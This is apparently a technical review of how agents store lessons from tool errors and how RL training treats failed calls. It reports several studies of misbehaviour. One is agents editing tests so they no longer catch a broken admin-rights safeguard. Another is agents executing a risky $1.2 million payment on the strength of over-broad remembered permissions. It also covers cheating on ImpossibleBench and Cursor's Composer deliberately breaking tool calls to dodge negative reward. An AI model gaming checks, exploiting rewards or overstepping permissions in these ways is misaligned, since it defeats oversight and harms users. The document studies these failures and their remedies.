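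The team then started fresh sessions with 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, the agent could find a reason to consult the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. A judge model rated the stakes of each task out of 10, with a median of 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks. The prompt for the later tasks included an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

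Each agent had either no memory, the raw transcript of a chore, or its own note. The table shows how often agents acted without asking on the first 200 tasks, averaged over everyday-life and coding tasks.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
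| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In one case, a user let Sonnet 4.6 delete benchmark results without checking first. The model's note began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the configuration in all ten runs when it had the note, but raised the problem every time when it didn't.

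The users had only asked the agents to stop interrupting them, but the notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run on their own. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely at least 66% of the time and Opus 4.7 at least 35% on every group of tasks, including those with no user to ask. Asking the agent to "prioritize speed here" had a similar effect. Of 575 notes written after that request, only 32 tied the priority to that task.

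The team also rated the scope of 599 permission notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of these notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Narrower notes were only slightly safer, with an unsafe action rate of 79.1% for notes in the three narrowest levels and 86.0% for notes in the broadest.

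A second experiment began with an actual permission error. Agents were given a test that failed because it was out of date. The code it tested was correct but read-only, so attempts to edit the code failed with "Permission denied". The right fix was to update the test. After ten such sessions, a typical note was an instruction to update the test whenever it conflicted with the protected code.

The team then reversed the situation in 50 cases, so that the test was correct and a safeguard in the protected code was broken. In one case, the broken safeguard gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role. In 82% of runs, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% without memory and less than 1% with raw transcripts. A single earlier session raised the rate to 54%. The agents had kept the workaround for the permission error but not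 the condition that it was right only because the test was out of date.

More capable models were not always safer. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, these notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by four points, and Fable 5's barely changed. The effect also extended beyond tool use, as Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, instead of 21%, when given notes from users who had asked for kindness.

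Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke these failures, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Nearly all the results come from Claude models. The harness also loaded the memory into every session, whatever the task.

### Choosing what to keep and how broadly to apply it

In most of these comparisons, agents acted unsafely less often with raw transcripts than with notes, but transcripts did not make them safe. On tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes. Transcripts also take up much more context than notes, and they include the text of failed calls, which very small models tend to copy.

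A reasonable compromise is to store a short lesson with a link to the full record, and have the agent open the record before any step that would be hard to undo. The link should also lead to later corrections. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines one-line memories whose source record has since been replaced. The line looks the same whether or not the record has been replaced, so the agent finds the correction only if it chooses to check that memory.

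The two systems with written rules for lessons differ on how specific a lesson should be. Tablan and colleagues require exact tool names and values, which suits tasks that recur. Cheng and colleagues forbid exact tool names, people and destinations, which suits attacks that reappear in new places. A lesson about an outage is useless without the name of the service. A lesson about a denial should name the exact account and project, but it should describe the forbidden effect, not just the call, so that it also rules out other ways to cause that effect, such as overwriting a release with an empty file.

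In the permission experiment, narrowly worded notes were almost as harmful as broad ones, so careful wording is not enough. The harness should check a lesson's conditions itself and load the lesson only when they match the current task. A note about deleting benchmark results would then never be loaded during a payment run. This remedy is plausible, but Liang and colleagues did not test it.

### When a lesson expires

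A time limit suits outages because they end without announcement. It suits changes to a service's rules less well, because a rule may last a day or five years. Wu tested an alternative on a simulated payments service, where agents stored fixes from error messages and reused them. The server gave each table of rules a version number and, when a table changed, listed the changed entries.

After a promotional code changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the right fix on its first try in 44.4% of the relevant tasks when it kept all its old fixes, and in 100% when the harness deleted only the outdated one. Deleting every fix from a changed table also removed fixes that were still valid, which cut first-try success on an unchanged rule from 66.7% to zero for four of the seven models. Wu rejects time limits as unnecessary when the server sends version numbers, but current services don't attach version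 numbers to the fixes they suggest, and an outage doesn't change any version.

*Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents stopped checking a tool's results after using it successfully, so when the tool silently changed, they reported failures as successes. Checking the result reliably prevented this but required extra model calls, and version labels were not a reliable substitute. Wu's harness may have done better because it deletes the outdated entry, so the model doesn't have to notice a label and act on it.

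A system should remove old lessons from the agent's context once newer ones replace them. *StaleBench* (2026) found that ranking memories by date puts the newest one first but leaves older entries that contradict it. Removing them works if the system can recognise that two entries are about the same fact.

### Who may edit a lesson

Tablan and colleagues tightly restrict how the agent edits its saved lessons. The agent can save lessons only after a task ends, so that a confident mistake mid-conversation doesn't enter the shared memory. It may not weaken a rule marked as verified, and if its experience conflicts with one, it saves a separate note. It may merge two verified rules only when similar situations call for different actions. A program also rejects any new rule that leaves out essential values from the correct solution.

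These restrictions protect good rules from bad edits, but they also keep outdated rules in place. The bank's policies never changed during the experiment, so this caused no problems. In a real bank, somebody would need the authority to retire a verified rule.

The agent can safely have broad rights to edit lessons about faults, because a wrong lesson that expires within an hour does little damage. It makes sense to let the agent add lessons about denials too, but only someone who could grant the denied permission should loosen or delete them, since the agent's task may be easier without them. Stored approvals need the same caution. Liang and colleagues suggest that the harness ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference.

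## Turning errors into rewards and penalties

A stored lesson works only while the harness loads it. Training changes the weights, so whatever the model learns from its errors carries over to every later task. The simplest training methods use only the fact that a call failed, not the error text. Developers can treat these failures in five ways.

| Treatment | What the model learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
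| Score only the final task | An error matters only if it changes the result | Failed calls in successful rollouts become more likely |
| Subtract a penalty per failed call | Make fewer failed calls | Making no calls also avoids the penalty |
| Give the failed call no credit | The steps around the error, but nothing about the error itself | Nothing discourages the error |
| Exclude the rollout | Nothing from that attempt | The model can learn to trigger the exclusion |
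| Make impossible actions unavailable | Which of the possible actions to choose | The model gets no practice with errors |

The last option suits errors that a harness can predict, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The harness leaves the tool out of the prompt or prevents the model from generating its name. *ScienceWorld* (2022), a benchmark of science tasks in a text simulation, found that agents given a list of valid actions generally did better than agents that also had to learn which actions were valid. But no list can show whether a server will answer. A model trained with such a list may also do badly in a harness that doesn't provide one.

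### Scoring only the final task

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer alone does not penalize unnecessary or faulty calls as long as the answer is right. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on each of three tasks: mathematics with a Python interpreter (ReTool), questions about images (OpenThinkImg) and simulated household chores (ALFWorld). In four of the six cases, training on the final result increased the share of rollouts with at least one failed call. The largest rise was from 1.4% to 12.6%, in a model whose accuracy barely changed.

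Failed calls stay in the context, so they can do harm even after the agent gets past them. The team paused ALFWorld attempts, inserted one to three failed turns, and let the model continue from the same state with the same number of actions left. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than with neutral turns of the same length. This is a reason to train agents to avoid errors as well as to complete tasks.

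### Choosing which errors to penalise

If a completed task earns a reward of 1 and each failed call subtracts 0.1, ten failed calls cancel out a success. That penalty could be sensible for malformed calls, which the model can avoid by reading the tool's definition, but it is a bad one to apply to every non-zero exit code. An agent repairing a failing test has to run the test, and the first run should end with exit code 1. Penalising that code would teach the agent to edit without testing. Penalising temporary faults would teach it to avoid the tools that had the most outages during training.

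Penalties also vary in size. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims with visual tools, penalises malformed calls and execution failures but caps the total penalty at 1.5. *Spurious Tool Use* subtracts 0.5 for each call that a judge model considers unnecessary. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can lead a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

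### How normalisation distorts a small penalty

Under GRPO, the size of a penalty can have almost no bearing on its effect. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail and four of them carry a penalty of 0.1 for a tool error. The rewards are four zeros and four values of −0.1, so the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are

$$\frac{0-(-0.05)}{0.05} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-0.1-(-0.05)}{0.05} = -1$$

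If four of the eight attempts had succeeded and there had been no penalty, the advantages would also have been +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes the model as hard to avoid tool errors as it would to complete the task.

The same penalty has a much smaller effect in a group with both successes and failures. If four attempts succeed, four fail, and two of each carry the penalty, the successes get an advantage of +1.09 without an error and +0.90 with one, and the failures get −0.90 without an error and −1.09 with one. The penalty changes an advantage by about 0.2, compared with 2 in the group where every attempt failed.

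Reducing the penalty to 0.01 doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages are still +1 and −1. *TAP* (2026) shows that once a penalty dominates the other reward differences in a group, increasing it further doesn't change the advantages either. If only one of $G$ rollouts is penalized, its advantage is then $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or −2.65 in a group of eight. A rollout that misspells an argument and one that deletes a database both get −2.65 if each is the only one penalized in its group of eight, even if the developer made the penalty for the deletion a hundred times larger.

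Suppose the four error-free attempts made no calls and only wrote a closing message. Every token of those messages gets +1, while every token of the attempts that hit an error gets −1, including the tokens of their useful steps. The model learns not to act, so more attempts make no calls in the next round. Once all eight attempts make no calls, the model learns nothing further from this task.

When all eight attempts succeed, the same full-size pressure is mostly useful, because the error-free attempts also completed the task.

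Other studies derive the same effect for other small rewards. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that when all answers in a group earn the same main reward, the weight of an extra reward approximately cancels out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together, because it enlarges differences that are mostly noise.

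In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), an agent in ALFWorld earned a small extra reward for improving its predictions of the next observation. With reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agent ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of its tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored its success rate to the level reached by training without the extra reward.

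However, none of the comparison runs in that study collapsed, even though they also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, the same normalisation, and many groups in which everything failed. The distortion always follows from the formula, but its consequences depend on whether the model can easily keep collecting the reward. An agent in ALFWorld chooses an action at every step, which probably removes the easiest way to avoid a penalty. An agent that can end a task at any time has more to gain from doing nothing.

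### Keeping a penalty in proportion

One remedy is to subtract the mean but skip the division, which shrinks the advantages in the example to +0.05 and −0.05. This worked for the ALFWorld agent, but *GDPO* (2026) reports that small Qwen2.5 models trained this way on tool calling got the required output format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

*GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately and then combines the results. Wang, An and colleagues applied this idea to tool errors. They score each rollout by the share of its tool calls that were valid and could run, and give a rollout with no calls a score of zero. They then compute one advantage from task success and another from this validity score, and mix them:

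$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)\,\hat A_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\hat A_{\text{tool}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a tool advantage of ±1 contributes only ±0.2 in any group, whether or not the task was completed. The zero score also reverses the result in the example above. If each of the four attempts that acted made five calls, one of which failed, they score 0.8 for validity, while the four that did nothing score 0. The attempts that acted now get +0.2 and the others get −0.2.

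The table compares three ways of training. The middle one adds the validity score to the task reward before normalising.

| Tasks and model | Accuracy, task reward only | Accuracy, validity added before normalising | Accuracy, normalised separately | Rollouts with an error, task reward only → normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 41.4% → 34.6% |
| ReTool, 8B | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 38.4% → 28.5% |
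| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 7.1% → 3.8% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% | 12.6% → 2.2% |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 84.2% → 64.1% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 18.3% → 15.8% |

Separate normalisation did best in all six cases. Adding the score before normalising also improved accuracy, but in the smaller ALFWorld model it raised the average share of the context taken up by failed calls from 23.7% to 36.1%, even though fewer rollouts contained an error. Failed calls must therefore have filled more of the context in the rollouts that still had errors.

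A score based on the share of valid calls is also easy to inflate. An agent with four valid calls out of five can raise it from 0.8 to 0.9 by reading five files it doesn't need. The table shows no sign that this hurt accuracy, but developers using such a score should watch the number of calls.

### Making inaction the worse choice

Two other training methods also prevent an agent from gaining by doing nothing. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce one of them, Environment Tuning, in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 tasks from a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. In the first of four stages, the agent earned one reward for the share of turns in the right format and another for the share of calls with valid arguments. It earned neither if it made no calls. This stage didn't reward completing tasks, but success on separate test tasks rose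 from 7.0% to 15.5%, presumably because malformed calls had caused many failures.

Later stages rewarded the share of turns that produced both the right state and the right result. Training through all four stages reached 36.9%, compared with 17.4% for ordinary GRPO trained on the full set from the start. The middle stages also gave the agent more helpful error messages, so the rewards don't account for the whole gain. When the team replaced the partial reward with an all-or-nothing one, the agent stayed near zero on tasks where a tool was missing or the request left out a detail.

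Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that a separate program, the verifier, can check. An honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one scores at least 2. The model loses 0.25 for each turn with no valid action and each time it resubmits an unchanged program. An attempt that never submits anything scores −1.5.

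The team needed that last rule because most early submissions scored close to zero. Without it, submitting nothing was no worse than trying, and the share of attempts that never submitted rose during the first 20 training steps. The team also capped the total of the 0.25 penalties. Without a cap, an honest submission that proved nothing and followed seven invalid turns would score −1.75, worse than submitting nothing.

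The largest model went from verifying 66.1% of new code-writing tasks to 93.5%. This gain came from the whole reward, so it doesn't show how much the invalid-turn penalty contributed. A failed variant shows how penalties can draw training away from the real goal. The team trained a second network to predict each attempt's reward and used its predictions to compute advantages. This network learned to predict the penalties, which depend on surface features of a program, better than the quality of the proof. The training reward rose while the share of new tasks verified fell.

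### Credit for individual steps

When a rollout succeeds, the methods so far reinforce its failed calls along with the steps that solved the task. Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025) removed this effect in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*. Their agent first learned from 42 expert demonstrations, then repeatedly attempted household tasks in ALFWorld and trained on its own successes. Normally every action in a success has a return of 1, but they set the return to 0 for any action that produced "Nothing happens", the simulator's message for an impossible action.

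The failed action stays in the context when the model trains on the next step, so the model can learn what to do after an error without learning to make it. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) treats failed actions the same way when training a model to imitate recorded attempts.

The table shows success rates, averaged over five runs, for GPT-2 medium, which is very small by current standards. The simulator generated half the goals from templates, and people wrote the rest in their own words.

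| What happens to failed actions | Template goals, familiar rooms | Template goals, new rooms | Human-written goals, familiar rooms | Human-written goals, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit as other actions | 76% | 68% | 35% | 37% |
| Zero credit | 82% | 76% | 39% | 44% |
| Deleted from the rollout | 79% | 74% | 40% | 45% |
| Whole rollout deleted | 80% | 75% | 36% | 43% |
| Zero credit, plus constructed failures | 87% | 78% | 51% | 55% |

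Zero credit beat equal credit in every column, though only the result on template goals in new rooms was statistically significant. Zero credit was hardly better than deleting the failed actions. Its main benefit was making the last row possible. For that version, a program inserted actions from a failed attempt into a successful attempt at the same goal and labelled each inserted action "Nothing happens". This gave the model more practice at continuing after errors. Some of those labels are false, because an action such as walking to a countertop may have worked in the original attempt. With zero credit, the model doesn't learn to make or avoid the mislabelled actions. Training on the same data with full credit lowered success by five or six points in every column.

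The rule relies on the simulator using one fixed message for failure, and it gives full credit to every action that ran, including pointless ones. It would also need a change to work with GRPO, which trains on failed rollouts as well as successful ones. Most tokens in failed rollouts have negative advantages, so giving a failed call zero credit would remove its penalty while training still discouraged the steps around it. Applying zero credit only in rollouts with a positive advantage avoids this.

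Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, assign credit to shell commands without using their exit codes. A parser reduces each command to its structure, and the method compares attempts that ran similar commands at the same point. For example, if four attempts start alike and one succeeds, their average score is 0.25. Two of them, including the success, list the folder next, and these two average 0.5. Listing the folder gets a credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 in both attempts, even the one that failed. The other two attempts average 0, so the alternative they chose gets −0.25. The full method combines this comparison with a second one between similar commands and with the result of the whole attempt.

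On tasks that needed both a text answer and edited files, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 21.9% with this method and at most 11.3% with the others tested. Without the two command comparisons, it solved 10.9%. On a harder set, the model solved 22.9% with this method and 27.1% with an older one called GiGPO. The new method led only when a separate program chose which files to show the agent. The results also varied erratically with how many consecutive commands the method compared, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A more basic limitation is that two commands can have the same structure but very different effects, as `rm -rf build` and `rm -rf src` do.

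Rewarding each turn separately can backfire. Ma, Zhang and colleagues chose to give one reward per attempt because per-turn rewards slightly favored unproductive extra turns, and the model learned to pad its attempts with them.

### How Cursor's model learned to break its tool calls

Discarding failed tool calls from training can teach a model to make them to avoid penalties. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The team at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

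A small calculation shows why breaking the call paid. Suppose a good result earns +1, a bad one earns −1, and the model has a chance $p$ of succeeding. An honest attempt has an expected reward of

$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p-1$$

If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6. Discarding examples with broken calls amounts to giving them a reward of 0, so a broken call is the better choice whenever the chance of success, $p$, is below 50%. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt is better at any chance of success above zero. A milder penalty only lowers the threshold. At −0.5, a broken call is still better when $p$ is below 25%.

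Training discarded all broken calls, so it never rewarded them. But on hard tasks, most honest attempts received a reward of −1, which made them less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so everything else became more likely, including broken calls.

Whether discarding attempts with broken tool calls encourages an agent to break calls depends on what each attempt is compared with. In GRPO, the advantages of the attempts that remain in a group add up to zero, so discarding the broken ones doesn't by itself encourage broken calls. Cursor learns from live requests, which users normally make only once, so it presumably can't compare several attempts at the same request.

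Exclusion can also make GRPO favour a less reliable action. Suppose an agent can build a project with a careful command that works 60% of the time, or a heavy one that works 40% of the time and otherwise exhausts the machine's memory until the harness stops the run. If the developers exclude the stopped runs, only the heavy command's successes remain. Training then favours the heavy command, although it completes fewer tasks.

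In Cursor's second case, which involved no errors, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

### When to exclude a rollout

A developer should exclude a rollout only if the failure would have happened whatever the agent did. If the agent's choices made the failure more likely, the rollout should receive a penalty.

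| What happened | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a malformed call and never recovered, or submitted nothing | Count as a failure |
| The agent's command used up the memory or the time limit | Count as a failure |
| The program that scores the task crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent's work | Score again, or exclude |
| An outage stopped every attempt at the task | Exclude the whole group |
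| A temporary fault interrupted one call and the agent finished anyway | Keep the rollout, with no penalty for the fault |
| The cause of a timeout is unclear | Repeat the command on an idle copy of the machine, and exclude only if it then finishes |

Timeouts are the hardest errors to classify. Ma, Zhang and colleagues count every verifier timeout as a failure, with limits of 30 or 90 seconds depending on the programming language. This keeps the model from being rewarded for proofs that the verifier can never finish checking, but it sometimes rejects a good proof when the machine is busy. During training, rejecting a good proof is the better mistake because the model can't learn to exploit it.

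Developers should monitor the share of excluded rollouts throughout training, separately for easy and hard tasks. Real outages should affect both about equally, except that hard tasks run longer and so have more chances to hit one. If exclusions rise with each new version of the model, mainly on tasks it tends to fail, the developers should read those rollouts before discarding any more.

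## Training on what the error says

A penalty makes a failed call less likely but doesn't indicate which call would work. Suppose an agent is choosing a version number for `create_release`. It gives "2" a probability of 60%, "2.0" 25%, "v2" 10%, and "2.0.0", the only valid value, 5%. If a penalty halves the probability of "2" and the others grow in proportion, "2.0" rises to 44% and "2.0.0" to only 9%, so the most likely call is still malformed. The server's error message, "version must look like 2.0.0", contained the right format, but the penalty doesn't use it.

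Other training methods use the text of the error as well as the fact that the action failed. They differ in what the model has in its context and what it learns to write.

| Method | In the context | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The request, the failed call and the error | A call that works |
| Distillation | The request only | What it would have written if it had already seen the error |
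| Prediction | The request and the failed call | The error itself |

### When every attempt fails

Error text is most valuable when every attempt in a group fails, because the scores then give GRPO no training signal. This is common on hard tasks. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, and often fewer than 15% of its rollouts succeeded. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, about 85% of 16-attempt groups will contain no successes (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85).

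*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier remedies that use only the scores. DAPO filters groups in which every attempt failed out of the training batch, so they no longer waste an update, but the model still learns nothing from those tasks. NGRPO recalibrates the advantages so that the failures count, which can be done by adding an imaginary success to the group. With eight real failures and one imaginary success, the mean reward is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of zero, which still only penalizes the failure.

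The team tested DAPO on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures tool use in long conversations. Filtering made little difference on this test. Qwen3-8B scored 43.12% with DAPO and 42.75% with ordinary GRPO, and the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse with DAPO.

### Correction: practising from the point of failure

Fission-GRPO, the method that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, lets the model practise continuing from its own failed calls.

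1. The model makes eight attempts at a request, and GRPO updates it in the usual way.
2. A program compares each attempt with a known correct call. If they differ, the program adds the failed call and a diagnostic message to the conversation.
3. The model makes a new group of attempts from that point, and the program scores them against one another, separately from the first group.

If all eight first attempts fail but two of eight new attempts succeed after the diagnostic message, the model learns from a request that had provided no training signal. Training doesn't reinforce the failed call, which is only part of the context in the third step. If all the new attempts also fail, the model still learns nothing from that request.

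Training starts with the newest failures, since the model may no longer make the older mistakes. Scores stayed stable when correction rounds were moderately far apart but dropped when they were rare.

When a call has an invalid format, the program writes a fixed parser message as the diagnostic message. For any other mistake, a second model, the *error simulator*, writes it. The simulator is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on about 2,000 failed calls, for which Claude Sonnet 4 had written error messages. It is given the failed call and the correct one, and has to write one or two sentences in the style of a real system error.

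To find out how much the message's content matters, the team also trained models with the same generic message for every error, which said that the call had failed and asked the model to check the function name and parameters. The table shows accuracy on BFCL.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, specific messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80% | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
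| Qwen3-4B | 19.37% | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75% | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Practice after a failure helped a little even with the generic message, but the specific messages accounted for 69% to 81% of the gain over GRPO. Qwen3-8B's recovery rate (the share of tasks with at least one failed call that it still completed) rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and by 11.8 points on long-context tasks. The share of tasks it solved without any error rose by only 1.75 points, so most of the improvement came from recovery.

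The extra attempts take computing time, so the team also gave GRPO the same number of updates. Fission-GRPO then scored 46.75% to GRPO's 41.75% in one comparison and 46.12% to 43.75% in another. GRPO's score varied by two points across these training lengths, so the smaller lead is less convincing.

In one file-handling task, the agent had moved `log.txt` into the `archive` folder, and a later search of the file failed with "No such file". The GRPO model guessed a path, failed again, and then called `ls` with an argument the tool doesn't have. The Fission-GRPO model ran `find` to locate the file, changed to that folder and completed the search.

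A simulator wrote the errors used in training. This keeps training costs low, but the simulated messages may be more helpful than real ones. Two annotators judged that 96% of a sample of 100 messages didn't reveal the answer. But the team's example of a message that doesn't reveal the answer is "parameter status expects value OPEN", which contains the value the model needs. Many real services return a vaguer error, or none at all. The simulator's instructions are also written as if every call it receives is wrong. If a call differs from the recorded one but is just as good, the simulator still writes an error, and the model trains on that false error.

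The gains carried over to tools outside the training set. When trained with Fission-GRPO instead of GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 37.4% of the shop tasks in τ-bench rather than 20.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 51.3% rather than 39.1%. The results were less consistent on the newer τ²-bench, where another variant of GRPO did better than Fission-GRPO on two of the three sets of tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model.

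### Learning the corrected attempt from the start

Fission-GRPO trains a model to recover after an error. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trains its model to get the task right the first time. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what to change and tries again. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on both attempts and the reflection.

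A further step trains the model to write the successful second attempt when it sees only the original task. If $x$ is the task, $y^{(2)}$ the second attempt and $r^{(2)}$ its reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(r^{(2)}>0)\,\log \pi(y^{(2)} \mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(r^{(2)}>0)$ drops second attempts that earned nothing. After training, the model needs neither the feedback nor the reflection.

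The team tested this on two grid games and a question-answering task with a search tool. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. The agent received a list of possible actions but not the rules. GRPO had ten attempts per task, and the new method had the same number, split into five first attempts and five second ones. Scores range from 0 to 1.

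| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | No stored reflections | Raw record instead of a reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, question answering | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
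| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The last column shows results when the model saw its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no reflection. These results were worse than the full method's in every case, and much worse than GRPO's on FrozenLake with Qwen3-4B. The full method also keeps a memory of reflections that led to a good second attempt, and shows them to the model when it reflects on later tasks. The memory helped on some tasks, but Olmo3-7B did slightly better at Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest this was because inaccurate early reflections had stayed in the memory.

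The Sokoban result is probably so strong largely because the game's rules were hidden. Once the model works out what a symbol means, that meaning holds in every later game. Many tool errors don't teach the model something that stays true from task to task. For example, the agent that guessed `src/dates.py` found the file only by listing the folder. If training rewards the model for opening the right path immediately, with only the user's request in its context, the model learns to guess paths it couldn't have known instead of listing the folder first.

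### Distillation: a better-informed copy as teacher

In distillation, a *student* model learns to match the probabilities of a *teacher* model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the same model in both roles. The teacher is the model with the error in its context.

The student first writes an answer $y$ to a task $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error and the input that caused it. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. The training program puts the feedback in its context and computes how likely the teacher would have been to write each token of the student's answer. It then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

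$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The program holds the teacher fixed during the update, so that the teacher doesn't drift towards the student and ignore the feedback. The advantage of any possible next token $v$ is

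$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the team's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave `+` a probability of 0.90 after `n`, and the teacher gives it 0.10. The advantage of `+` is then ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.20. If the student gave a closing bracket 0.08 in the same position and the teacher gives it 0.85, the bracket's advantage is ln(0.85/0.08) ≈ +2.36. A token gets zero advantage if both give it the same probability. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same advantage, and none to a bracket directly after `n`, because the model didn't write one there. SDPO therefore makes a specific alternative more likely, which a penalty can't do.

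The team trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback came from half of each problem's tests and the score from the full set, so the result appears to measure improvement on problems the model had practised.

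The error text was only part of the reason, because SDPO can also show the teacher a successful attempt from the group when there is one. The team compared different contexts for the teacher after 60 training steps.

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The environment's output only | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt only | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of information | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's failed answer | 44.5% |

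With the environment's output alone, the student did no better than GRPO, although GRPO had 80 steps to reach its 41.2%. Adding the failed answer made the result worse and the teacher's new answers less original. Of those new answers, 30% led to the same output as the failed one, compared with 10% when the failed answer was left out. Gumaan found a similar copying effect in much smaller models.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret its own errors. It did only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A mixture of 90% GRPO advantage and 10% SDPO advantage worked better than SDPO alone on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse on the 8-billion-parameter one. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the student's latest weights at every step, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. The best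 accuracy was 49.3% when the teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's.

With SDPO, a model can learn from a task before it has ever solved it. The team tested this on nine problems that the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts, training on each problem separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation in which the model kept seeing its earlier errors. SDPO also solved one problem that neither of the other methods did, after 321 attempts. The teacher could rarely solve such problems at first, so a teacher can identify which parts of a wrong answer to change even when it can't write a right one.

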